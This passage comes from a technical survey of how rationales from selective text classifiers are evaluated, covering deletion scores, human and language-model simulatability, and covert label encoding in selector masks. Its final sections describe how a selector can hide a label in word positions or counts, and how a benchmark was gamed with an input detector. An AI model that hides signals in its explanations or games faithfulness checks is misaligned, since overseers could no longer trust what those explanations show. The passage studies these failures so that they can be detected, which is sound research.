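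A researcher could instead pass all 13 words to the predictor. But the predictor has trained only on short selections, so its output for a complete review may be unreliable. A second classifier, trained on full reviews, would give more sensible probabilities, but the scores would then describe that classifier and not the selective model.

If comprehensiveness is measured by running the whole selective model again on the nine remaining words, the selector makes a new choice, perhaps "fine", and the predictor receives only that word. Passing all nine words straight to the predictor avoids this, but again gives it a kind of input it was not trained on.

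Published evaluations often avoid the problem. DeYoung and colleagues skip deletion scores for selective models because they consider these models faithful as long as the selector and predictor are independent. Chrysostomou and Aletras leave out selective models because they want to explain an existing classifier. They note that other studies, including the one that introduced FRESH, train a separate classifier on the rationales alone. Anyone reporting a deletion score for a selective model therefore needs to state which component produced each probability.

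### Human rationales and the empty text

If human highlights are a good standard for rationales, they should do well on deletion tests. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this on six datasets, including "Movies" and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They trained four types of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, on full texts, then tested them on the highlights and on the remaining words.

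The highlights often scored poorly. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, generally the most accurate classifier, than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 with RoBERTa and far lower with the two older methods. The same highlights can therefore score well or poorly depending on the classifier.

One cause is the label that a classifier predicts for an empty text. One of the datasets consists of comments by Wikipedia editors, labelled for personal attacks. Annotators highlighted the attacks, so a polite comment such as "makes sense . have a good one ." has an empty rationale. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so deleting the entire comment lowered the probability of that label by only 0.029, which made the empty rationale almost perfectly sufficient by the formula.

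To correct for this, Carton and colleagues compare each score with the null difference, the fall in probability when the whole text is deleted.

null difference = p(label | full text) − p(label | empty text)

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

They count negative differences as zero and limit both results to the range from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The next table shows both results for the sample review, whose raw scores are 0.05 and 0.35, using three classifiers that differ only in their output for an empty text.

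| p(negative) for an empty text | Null difference | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the rationale does no better than an empty text, so its normalised sufficiency is 0. The comprehensiveness of 1 is less informative because it is capped. Without the cap it would be 7, since the remaining words include "fine" and push the probability well below that of an empty text. The null difference is therefore not a true upper limit, and normalised scores become unstable when this difference is small.

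Normalisation removed most of the apparent sufficiency of the rationales for polite comments. On "Movies", however, highlights were still more comprehensive for negative reviews than for positive ones, so the classifier's preference for one label can't explain that gap. Both scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off. Carton and colleagues warn that these changes could determine the result of a close comparison between methods.

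### Sufficiency as a measure of information

Researchers often treat a good sufficiency score as a sign that a rationale is informative. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this on six datasets with human highlights or similar annotations. Two cover argument detection and hate speech, one has sentence pairs that may contradict each other, and one is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They adapted the other two from datasets that mark names and grammatical phrases. They trained four transformers of similar size: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo.

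They compared sufficiency with three other measurements:

- whether the model predicted the right label for the full text
- how well a separate classifier learned to find the highlighted words
- how much the model improved when training also pushed its attention towards those words

Kamp and colleagues found no reliable relationship between low sufficiency scores and correct predictions, easily found words or larger improvements, all of which would be expected if low scores identified informative rationales. Across datasets, sufficiency was unrelated to how easily the words could be found. For BERT, lower scores were associated with larger improvements (a correlation of −0.49), but with only six datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

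For individual texts, the scores were either unrelated to correct predictions or related in the opposite direction from the one expected. On the task where attention training had helped BERT most, the retrained BERT was right 62 percentage points more often on the tenth of texts with the highest, supposedly worst, scores than on the tenth with the lowest. For ModernBERT, the gap was one point.

This pattern may partly result from how the score is calculated. In their opening illustration, Kamp and colleagues calculate it for the correct label rather than the predicted one. If they do so throughout, deleting words can lower the correct label's probability by at most 0.30 if it starts at 0.30, but by up to 0.95 if it starts at 0.95. High scores would then be more common among correct predictions even if all the highlights were equally informative.

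Their interpretation is still persuasive, because it follows from the formula. They propose renaming the score "contextual impact", since it measures how much the words outside the rationale change the prediction. Suppose the sample review praised the cast so warmly that the model gave "negative" only 0.70 on the full text. The four selected words would still give 0.90 on their own, so the rationale would be no more informative, but sufficiency would improve from 0.05 to −0.20.

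### Text unlike the training data

A more basic objection to both scores is that the words left after deletion rarely form normal text. The classifier was trained on complete reviews, not on fragments like "The cast is fine but the plot is and". When the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unnatural wording that remains.

Strange text can also leave the probability high. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that seemed least important to a model, and stopped when the next deletion would change its prediction. They began with question answering and sentence comparison. One question, about a passage on the inventor Nikola Tesla, was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model still gave the right answer when only "did" remained, and its confidence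 rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The shortened questions had about two words left on average. People who answered them about text passages had an F1 score of 32, compared with 81 for the full questions. When people chose between the remaining words and random words, they picked each about equally often. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis on the IMDB reviews.

A good sufficiency score can therefore come from a word that carries no evidence. If a classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.94 from the word "and" alone, "and" would score as a more sufficient rationale than "dull" and "far too long". Feng and colleagues searched for such leftover words, so their results don't show how often an ordinary rationale scores well for the same reason.

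Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the usual version of the objection is imprecise. For a given trained model, removing the words clearly caused the fall. But the model was never trained on text with words deleted, so its output depends partly on accidents such as its random starting values. The score therefore partly reflects those accidents, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

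The result also depends on how the words are deleted. A researcher can cut them out, replace them with a placeholder, turn their vectors into zeros, or stop the transformer from attending to them. With BERT on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, deleting the same words gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with placeholders. Selective models commonly use zero vectors, but their predictors are trained on inputs that contain them.

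Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, manipulated the scores by exploiting the fact that cut text looks unusual. They added a detector that recognises whether an input is a full text, a rationale or a remainder. The classifier handles full texts as before, but the system gives the predicted label a probability of 1 for rationales and 0 for remainders.

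On "Movies", comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for rationales based on attention, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for words highlighted at random. The classification F1 stayed at 92.4, and the rationales for the full reviews did not change. No ordinary model contains such a detector, but the experiment shows that a worthless rationale can score highly.

### Retraining and random masks

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the supposedly important parts from the training and test data, retraining the model, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Because the retrained model has learned from text with deletions, the fall can't be due to unfamiliar input. But this method takes a new training run for each share of the text removed, and it assesses a whole set of explanations at once, so it can't score the rationale for one review. Hsia and colleagues add that the retrained model is different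 from the one being explained.

Carton and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa on human highlights alone. In four of the six datasets, it then classified the highlights more accurately than it had after training on full texts, which suggests that unfamiliar input had caused some of its earlier errors. Selective models are already trained on rationales, but not on the text left after the rationale is removed, which is used to measure comprehensiveness.

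Hase and colleagues prefer to prepare the model for cut text during its original training. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Researchers can then score individual rationales for the model they actually use. The method doubles the number of texts in each training batch and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on cut texts by up to 22.9 points.

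The deletion scores often became much worse. For a method that tries many random selections and keeps the best, comprehensiveness fell from 0.56 to 0.32 on a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to reach when the input is unfamiliar to the model, because some selections then push its confidence close to 0 or 1. They think it is a mistake to choose the standard model because it scores better. Applying their remedy to a finished classifier changes the classifier, and they don't claim that the remedy removes every effect of the random starting values.

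Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to make low-confidence predictions on the meaningless fragments left after deletion. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the average length of the shortened questions about text passages rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. Training on inputs cut at random to the same lengths didn't help, so random deletion may miss the specific fragments that make a model overconfident. Other researchers train separate evaluators on random subsets of words, mainly to detect encoding, but these evaluators are again different models from the one under study.

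*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a milder form of deletion that removes only part of each word's vector. To test sufficiency, this method keeps each number in the vector with a probability equal to the word's importance score, so important words stay mostly intact. This makes the altered text less strange, but it doesn't help with a selective model whose mask contains only ones and zeros, because the method would then keep every number in the selected words' vectors and remove all the others, as ordinary deletion does.

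### Repeated evidence

A good rationale can get a poor comprehensiveness score even if the model handles cut text perfectly. For the review "The plot is dull the acting is dull and the ending is dull", a classifier might give "negative" a probability of 0.95 with all three occurrences of "dull", 0.94 with two, 0.93 with one and 0.50 with none.

| Selected words | Rationale only | Remainder | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
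|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" once | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "dull" twice | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "dull" three times | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |

In a text that contains "dull" three times, a rationale consisting of one "dull" almost fully supports the prediction, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because the other two remain after it is deleted. Adding a second "dull" to the rationale hardly raises this score. Dividing by the null difference, here 0.45, raises the one-word rationale's comprehensiveness only from 0.01 to 0.02.

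In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, a comment contained two insults, but the annotators had highlighted only the first. The highlight was perfectly sufficient, but its comprehensiveness was 0.001. In *Lost in Interpretation*, a 2026 paper on explanations across languages, this combination means that the cited evidence can stand alone but the model could have predicted the same label from other cues.

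Redundancy is especially common in film reviews. When Hsia and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tenth of the words from the "Movies" reviews, the classifier's average confidence in its original prediction was still 77.7%. Carton and colleagues removed random parts of the human highlights and returned those words to the rest of the text. On "Movies", the highlights stayed sufficient even after losing many words, so many of their words were either irrelevant or redundant. Comprehensiveness fell quickly, which suggests redundancy, because a few returned words were enough to restore the prediction.

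Whether a low score is a fault depends on the purpose of the rationale. A reviewer who disputes the first "dull" gains nothing if the other two would lead to the same label, so it would be useful to list all the evidence. But if a selective model's predictor received only one "dull", a rationale with all three would misdescribe its input.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly redundancy limits the scores. It compares two small models, each with four inputs. The first model outputs 0.7 if input 1 or 2 is on, plus 0.3 if input 3 or 4 is on. The second adds each amount only if both inputs in the pair are on. All inputs start switched on, so both models initially output 1. Comprehensiveness here is the average fall in output as the inputs are switched off one at a time, in the order of an importance ranking.

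For the first model, switching off the inputs in the best order (1, 2, 3, 4) gives falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which average 0.60. For the second, switching off input 1 and then input 3 gives falls of 0.7 and 1, and the average over all four steps is 0.925. Even the worst order for the second model scores 0.65, higher than the best order for the first. Comparing their raw scores would therefore favour the second model regardless of the quality of the explanations.

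Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deleting the words, so for long texts they keep only a few promising orders at each step. Keeping five orders still takes roughly 87,000 passes through the classifier for a 132-word review, the median length in their IMDB sample, if each word counts as one input. The rescaling changed which models appeared most faithful.

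Their method needs a ranking of the words, which a yes-or-no mask doesn't provide. A similar correction for selective models could compare a rationale's comprehensiveness with that of the highest-scoring selection of the same length. In the review that uses "dull" three times, no single word can score above 0.01, so choosing one "dull" would get the maximum corrected score.

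## Whether another reader reaches the same answer

Researchers can test a rationale by giving it to a reader who had no part in choosing it, either a person or a second model. Deletion tests instead return part of the text to the classifier under study. If "dull" and "far too long" are good evidence that the sample review is negative, most readers who see only those four words should answer "negative".

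### The true label and the model's output

Researchers compare the reader's answer with the true label to measure how much the rationale reveals about the text, or with the model's output to measure how well the rationale helps someone predict what the model does (simulatability).

Comparing a reader's answers with the model's output gives a different result from comparing them with the correct labels only when the model is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and a person who ignores its rationales and reads the full reviews gets all 100 right. This person matches the classifier's output 90 times without learning anything about the classifier. If the reviews were chosen so that the classifier got 50 of the 100 wrong, the same person would match only 50, no better than guessing. A test of simulatability therefore needs to include many of the model's errors and to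 compare readers who see the rationales with readers who see random words or no explanation.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output from a text and its explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees a text with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version. For instance, a reader who sees "dull" selected as the explanation for a negative review might expect a less negative prediction if "gripping" replaced it.

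Altering a text can also change which words a selective model picks. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) made small changes to texts that left the prediction the same, and about 30% of these changes still altered the rationale. A reader who correctly predicts the label for an altered text therefore can't assume that the model used the same words as it did for the original.

### Two models that exchange rationales

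Dai and colleagues used a second model as the reader. They trained two selective models independently and had them exchange rationales whenever their predictions differed. They reasoned that a predictor might make good use of evidence its own selector had missed, just as checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than finding one.

The exchange follows three rules:

1. If both models predict the same label from their own rationales, that label stands.
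2. If they disagree, each predictor receives the other model's rationale. If the first model's rationale changes the second predictor's answer to the first model's label, and the reverse doesn't happen, the first model's rationale and label win. The same applies the other way round.
3. In all other disagreements, the model with the higher confidence wins. Confidence is the probability that a predictor gives to its chosen label when it receives its own rationale.

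Suppose the first model selects "dull" and "far too long" from the sample review, and the second selects "fine but".

| | Given "dull" and "far too long" | Given "fine but" |
|---|---|---|
| First predictor | negative, 0.90 | negative, 0.55 |
| Second predictor | negative, 0.80 | positive, 0.65 |

The first model predicts "negative" from its own rationale, and the second predicts "positive" from its own. The first rationale changes the second predictor's answer, but the second rationale, "fine but", doesn't change the first predictor's. The final label is therefore "negative", and the rationale is the first model's four words. If the first predictor had answered "positive" for "fine but", each rationale would have changed the other model's answer. The third rule would then have compared 0.90 with 0.65 and still selected the first model.

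The next table gives results for the two nearly identical models whose accuracy under a word limit appeared earlier. It lists each model's accuracy for each type of disagreement.

| Dataset and penalty | Accuracy alone | After exchange | Texts where one rationale wins | Accuracy on these | Texts decided by confidence | Accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, stricter | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.58 | 694 | 0.41, 0.43 | 2,341 | 0.30, 0.26 |
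| 20 Newsgroups, looser | 0.58, 0.57 | 0.60 | 493 | 0.38, 0.44 | 2,050 | 0.31, 0.27 |
| IMDB, stricter | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1,802 | 0.66, 0.65 | 2,437 | 0.59, 0.59 |
| IMDB, looser | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1,347 | 0.66, 0.64 | 2,398 | 0.58, 0.60 |

When two models disagree about an IMDB review, exactly one of them is right, so choosing between them at random would give an accuracy of 0.50. Accuracies are so low on 20 Newsgroups because both models can be wrong. Judging from the overall figures, each newsgroups model alone was right in a little under a quarter of the disagreements, compared with about 31% after the exchange.

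The gain disappears when the rationales contain almost the whole text or no words at all, because the two models then exchange identical rationales. It generally shrinks as the penalties loosen, since longer rationales overlap more and the models disagree less often. The rules also fail if one model is much weaker than the other. With IMDB accuracies of 80% and 60%, the combination did slightly worse than the better model alone. Dai and colleagues suggest that a good rationale may not change a poor predictor's answer, and that a poor predictor can be overconfident. At the stricter IMDB setting, the winning rationales averaged 14.9 words and the losing ones 15.1, so the rules don't simply favour longer rationales.

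### Better rationales or just two models

Combining two classifiers usually improves accuracy even if neither provides a rationale. Dai and colleagues compare their method only with its two component models, not with a plain ensemble, such as one that averages the two models' probabilities. Their results therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from exchanging rationales.

With two labels, the exchange amounts to a majority vote among four predictions per text, one for each pairing of a predictor with a rationale. When the second rule selects a rationale, three of the four predictions agree, as in the example. In all other disagreements, the predictions split two to two and confidence breaks the tie.

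A plain ensemble, which averages the two models' probabilities, would decide these ties the same way. If one model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 and the other gives "positive" 0.65, the average for "negative" is (0.90 + 0.35)/2 = 0.625. With two labels, the average always favours the more confident model's label. The exchange's advantage over averaging, if any, can therefore come only from reviews where one rationale wins.

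At the stricter IMDB setting, the exchange gets about 500 more reviews right than choosing at random would, and about 220 of these come from the ties. If confidence were also right 59% of the time on the other 1,802 reviews, averaging alone would have gained about 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the exchange. This estimate is rough, because confidence may be more reliable on those reviews than on the ties, but it suggests that most of the improvement is the ordinary benefit of using two models.

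On IMDB, accuracy is 0.64 to 0.66 where one rationale wins and 0.58 to 0.60 for ties. This is consistent with the idea that good evidence works for other readers, but we would expect the same difference from any vote, since a three-to-one majority is usually more reliable than a tie.

Dai and colleagues also combine two kinds of tie that have different causes. If each rationale changes the other model's answer, the predictors agree about both rationales, and the models disagree only because their selectors chose different words. If neither rationale changes the other model's answer, the predictors themselves disagree. Reporting the two kinds separately would show how often the choice of words caused the disagreement.

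A second model is also not a fully independent reader if it learned from the same data. Dai and colleagues assume that their models rarely select strong evidence for a wrong label. Raw newsgroup posts could violate this assumption, because two models trained on them might both learn to associate "Posting" with atheism. If one model then selected that word as its rationale, the word would easily change the other's prediction, even though it has nothing to do with religion.

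### People who see only the selected words

Dai and colleagues also tested their rationales on people. They chose 40 IMDB reviews on which the models disagreed, ten for each of the four outcomes (either model winning by rationale or by confidence). Three annotators saw both models' rationales for each review, but not the reviews. For each rationale, they guessed whether the review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 0 (a random guess) to 3.

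| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, winning rationales | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, losing rationales | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Confidence, winning rationales | 1.20 | 1.38 | 0.75 |
| Confidence, losing rationales | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.50 |

With 40 rationales in each group, the largest difference in accuracy is only two answers. The reviews were also deliberately difficult, since the models had disagreed about all of them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators saw both rationales for a review and may have used one when judging the other, despite instructions not to, which could have made the two groups look more alike.

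The losing rationales also show how the true label and the model's output can differ. The winning model was right in about 62% of such disagreements, so the losing model was right in about 38%. If the annotators had always chosen the same label as the model that selected the words, they would have scored about 0.38 on the losing rationales. They scored 0.48 to 0.70. Assuming that the scores refer to the true label, the annotators often reached the right answer from words that had led the model to the wrong one, so those words misled them about the model's prediction.

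*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger test that compared people's answers with the model's output. Its method, L2X, trains a selector to pick the words most informative about the output of an already trained classifier, here a convolutional network with 90% accuracy on IMDB. Mechanical Turk workers judged the sentiment of 500 reviews after seeing only ten words from each. Reviews in the dataset average 231 words. The workers' combined judgement matched the classifier's output for 84.4% of the reviews. When the classifier was given only the ten words, it matched its original output for just over 90%.

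Chen and colleagues point out that 84.4% is higher than the 83.3% reported for people who read complete reviews. But they excluded reviews that workers judged neutral because the selected words expressed no sentiment or balanced praise and criticism. This removes some of the selector's failures from the score, so the comparison doesn't show that ten words are better than the whole review.

Excluding neutral answers can change which method looks better. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 30 students and 50 IMDB reviews, and reported the share of neutral answers. They compared L2X, LIME and their own method, AIM, which learns a weight for each word and each label. The last column below counts neutral answers as failures.

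| Method | Accuracy without neutral answers | Neutral answers | Accuracy with neutral answers counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1% | 8.4% | about 83% |
| L2X | 83.0% | 12.2% | about 73% |
| LIME | 84.1% | 19.2% | about 68% |

LIME is slightly ahead of L2X in the first column but behind it in the last. Vo and colleagues used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so their test can't distinguish predicting the true label from predicting the model's output.

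The studies with ten words used explanations of classifiers that were already trained. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a selective model that could be set to keep a chosen share of each text. They took 100 "Movies" reviews that the model had labelled correctly and showed workers either the model's rationale or randomly selected words of the same total length. The workers guessed the sentiment of the full review. No worker saw the same review twice, so none could piece it together from several rationales. The table gives the F1 scores for negative reviews.

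| Share of words shown | Model's rationale | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

With 10% of the text, overall accuracy was 0.61 using the model's rationales and 0.63 using random words. Longer rationales were clearly more useful, with the improvement levelling off only at around 40% of the text. Shen and colleagues note that most earlier studies on this dataset kept between 10% and 30%.

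A rationale long enough for a predictor may therefore be too short for a person. A predictor learns from thousands of short selections and can rely on associations that people don't notice. Chen and colleagues got much better results from even shorter selections, but they excluded neutral reviews and combined several workers' answers. Their method also picks individual words, whereas the selective model favoured phrases, and phrases may use up a short word limit on words that express no sentiment.

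### Guessing the model's output

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, designed a test that can separate the model's output from the true label. She trained a small neural network on each of two tasks, "Movies" reviews and the choice between Christianity and atheism in 20 Newsgroups. Crowd workers saw the full text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and had to guess the network's output, even if they thought it was wrong. About 35% of the judgements were of texts the network had misclassified.

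The highlights came from LIME, deleting one word at a time, gradients or random choice. The table shows how often workers guessed the network's output for film reviews with ten highlighted words.

| True label and network's output | Random highlights | Gradient highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, predicted positive | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Negative, predicted negative | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Negative, predicted positive | 0.58 | 0.82 |
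| Positive, predicted negative | 0.36 | 0.73 |

The last row covers reviews that the network misclassified. Workers who saw random highlights mostly chose the true label. With gradient highlights, 73% correctly predicted the network's wrong label, although they could read the entire review. This is better evidence of simulatability than a high score on reviews the network classified correctly, where workers can match its output by judging the text for themselves.

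Nguyen then compared the workers' success with two automatic scores. One is the share of words that must be deleted, in order of importance, before the prediction changes. The other, which is much like comprehensiveness, is the average fall in the predicted probability as the ten most important words are deleted one by one.

On both scores and in the workers' results, random highlights did worst, and LIME did better with 5,000 altered copies of each text than with 500. The scores matched the workers' results much less closely for individual explanations. On the film reviews, the rank correlation between the fall in probability and the share of workers who guessed correctly was 0.15 to 0.16 when the network was right and 0.29 to 0.37 when it was wrong. Nguyen calls these correlations moderate, but even 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in ranks. Deletion scores can therefore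 be used to identify a poor method, but they only weakly predict whether a particular rationale will help a reader.

One of the newsgroup correlations was negative (−0.16). Among correctly classified posts from one of the two groups, explanations with better deletion scores led to slightly worse guesses. Nguyen suggests that the network relied on misleading features that confused the workers. In one case, it confidently assigned an atheism post to Christianity, and the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "question". These words were more common in the Christianity group, but the workers couldn't know that and guessed "atheism".

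The same thing happened with a negative film review that the network had labelled positive. The highlights included "quentin" and "clint", names it had learned to associate with praise, and most workers guessed wrong. These highlights may describe the network accurately, but a reader can't use them without knowing what it learned. Nguyen proposes also showing how often each word occurs in each class, which would give readers evidence that the network was using "quentin" as a shortcut.

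### Language models as readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two models to predict a classifier's outputs, one with explanations and one without. It uses the difference in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people, citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with human evaluations.

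Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give reason for caution in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They had four language models, each with at most 15 billion parameters, predict the outputs of existing classifiers. In most conditions, they first gave the models examples with the classifier's predictions, and in some of these conditions they added explanations. The models then labelled new texts without explanations. The classifier had got half of these new texts wrong.

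On IMDB, the language models' answers matched the true label almost 100% of the time whichever explanation they had seen, so the explanations barely changed their answers. Because the examples were split evenly between correct and incorrect predictions, the models must have matched the classifier's output only about half the time. Explicitly telling them to simulate the classifier didn't help and generally lowered their scores.

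One remedy is to rename the labels "Class_1" and "Class_2", so that a language model has to learn from the examples what each class means. Poché and colleagues found that this creates a different shortcut. An explanation that only gave the predicted class's real name beat all the others they tested in this comparison, because it revealed what the anonymous labels stood for. They recommend including this baseline in any such test, along with extra examples of the classifier's errors.

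Poché and colleagues tested word scores, broader concepts and written explanations, but not the rationales of selective models. Much of the recent interest in simulatability concerns explanations that language models write about themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, tests them on both people and language models. These explanations can mention things that are not in the text, so their success wouldn't show that a few words selected from the text are equally helpful.

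### Persuasive words

A reader can check whether the selected words lead to a label, but can't tell why the selector chose them. Suppose the country's name leads a selector to decide that the invented review about Iran is negative, and the selector then selects "disappointed". A person or a second model would probably answer "negative" from that word, which matches the model's output.

Counterfactual simulation could reveal that the country's name caused the prediction, because a reader who had seen only "disappointed" wouldn't expect a different country to change it. But someone would first have to suspect the country's name, and nothing in the rationale would lead them to do so.

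## How a selector can decide in secret

Researchers often describe selective models as faithful by design. Jain and colleagues called their separately trained models "faithful by construction" in 2020, and Dai and Goebel made the same claim in 2026 for jointly trained models, including those they tested on IMDB. The argument has four steps:

1. The predictor receives only the selected words.
2. It therefore can't use any other word.
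3. The predictor alone produces the label.
4. The selected words therefore explain the label.

The first three steps hold, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. The model's output is f(z⊙x), and the selector computes the mask z from all of x, so a dropped word can still affect which words reach the predictor, even though it never reaches the predictor itself.

Suppose the selector keeps "dull" and "far too long" from the sample review. If a researcher freezes the mask and changes "fine" to "superb", the predictor receives the same four words and gives the same label. If the researcher runs the whole model on the changed review, the selector may pick "superb" instead, and the label may become positive. The label would then have changed because of an edit to a word outside the original rationale.

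Zheng, Booth and colleagues, in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, compare the rationale to the embedding in an image classifier, the list of numbers that the network's last layer uses to choose a label. The label depends only on the embedding, and similar pictures tend to have similar embeddings, but researchers rarely accept an embedding as an explanation because a black box produced it. A black box also produces the rationale, which looks more like an explanation only because it consists of words. Most researchers already accept that the predictor can be a black box, so Zheng and colleagues ask which part of the model is interpretable if the selector is one too.

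### Encoding the label in the mask

A selector can pass on a label through the position of the words it keeps. Suppose it classifies the full review, then keeps the first word if the review is positive and the last word if it is negative. The predictor only has to learn which label each position stands for. From the sample review it would receive "long", which happens to look like a sensible reason. It would classify "I was bored from the first scene to the last" with equal confidence from the word "last", which gives no reason for the label.

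This is the clearest case of encoding, in which the selector's choice of words conveys information about the label beyond what the words themselves say. Jacovi and Goldberg call the result a Trojan explanation, because the rationale carries information in a way the reader doesn't expect.

The usual training loss favours such a code because no term in it measures whether the selected words are good evidence. With λ₁ at 0.01 and λ₂ at 0.005, the loss for "dull" and "far too long" was 0.160. Suppose the selector classifies full reviews so reliably that the predictor can give "negative" a probability of 0.95 whenever it receives a last word. The prediction loss is then 0.051, the one word adds 0.010 and the one mask switch adds 0.005, for a total of 0.066.

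Limiting the rationale to a few words hardly restricts the selector's ability to encode the label in the positions it chooses. One position out of 80 can carry log₂ 80 = 6.3 bits, and naming one of 20 newsgroups takes only about 4.3. The position of a single selected word in an 80-word post could therefore identify the group, with four positions available for each group. An IMDB label takes only one bit, and one position in a 200-word review can carry 7.6. The stricter newsgroup models of Dai and colleagues kept about 11 of 80 words, which allows roughly ten trillion masks, or 43 bits.

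Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that a length penalty can make encoding the best solution in joint training when the penalty rises with every selected input. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than inputs, the solution with the lowest loss selects at most one input. When the label is uncertain, the selector can encode probabilities instead. With 200 positions to choose from, it could encode the probability that a review is negative in steps of about half a percentage point.

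They also show that such a code can arise in practice. They trained L2X, the method used in the earlier test with ten words per film review, to select a single pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit. The predictor then named the digit correctly 96% of the time. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the predictor must have relied on the pixel's position.

The proof describes the best possible solution, which training may never find. Dai and colleagues trained their newsgroup models under the kind of penalty the proof covers, and the models kept 11 words and reached an accuracy of only about 0.55. A selector that had found an efficient one-word code would have kept fewer words.

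### When the predictor can read positions

The code of first and last words works only if the predictor has information about each word's position in the text. Dai and Goebel's models provide it by adding word positions after masking. A convolutional network that keeps only each filter's strongest response loses most of this information, though it can still detect whether two selected words were neighbours.

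FRESH trains its predictor on the extracted words alone. If the predictor receives them as a new, shorter text, "long" from the end of a review looks the same as "long" from the beginning, so the selector cannot signal the label through a word's original position. It can still signal the label through the number of words. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a classifier reads the full text, and a selector then keeps the first word if the classifier's prediction is positive and the first two if it is negative. A predictor trained on these selections can match the full-text classifier's accuracy without any position information. Fixing the number of words would prevent this, but a selector could still choose words whose identity reveals the label.

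Requiring longer and more sensible rationales doesn't solve the problem either. A selector could keep the one or two signal words and add all the relevant evidence, which the predictor could then ignore. Zheng and colleagues point out that the extra words would make the code harder to notice.

### Turning neutral words into signals

A word that doesn't help predict the label in ordinary text can become a perfect signal if the selector keeps it in only one class. "The" is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, so finding it in a review leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.5. But the predictor learns from the cases where the selector kept "the", and the probability of "negative" in those cases can be very different.

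Let a be the share of negative reviews in which the selector keeps "the", and b the share of positive reviews in which it does. Bayes' rule gives

P(negative | "the" selected) = a · P(negative) / [a · P(negative) + b · P(positive)]

IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so this simplifies to a/(a + b). The same reasoning gives (1 − a)/(2 − a − b) for the reviews where the selector does not keep "the".

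| a (negative reviews) | b (positive reviews) | P(negative), "the" selected | P(negative), "the" not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |

In the last row, "the" never appears in the rationale of a positive review, so the predictor can classify a review as negative with certainty whenever it receives the word. The reviews are the same as in the first row. With 20 newsgroups, a selector could reserve a different common word for each group.

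*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a confusion between two probabilities. Researchers treat the pairs of rationales and labels as evidence of P(Y|Z), the probability of label Y given words Z in the data. But a particular selector g chose those words, so the predictor learns P(Y|Z, g). Variables that are independent in the data can become dependent once a selector has chosen what to keep. Cleaning the dataset doesn't prevent this, because the selector creates the association.

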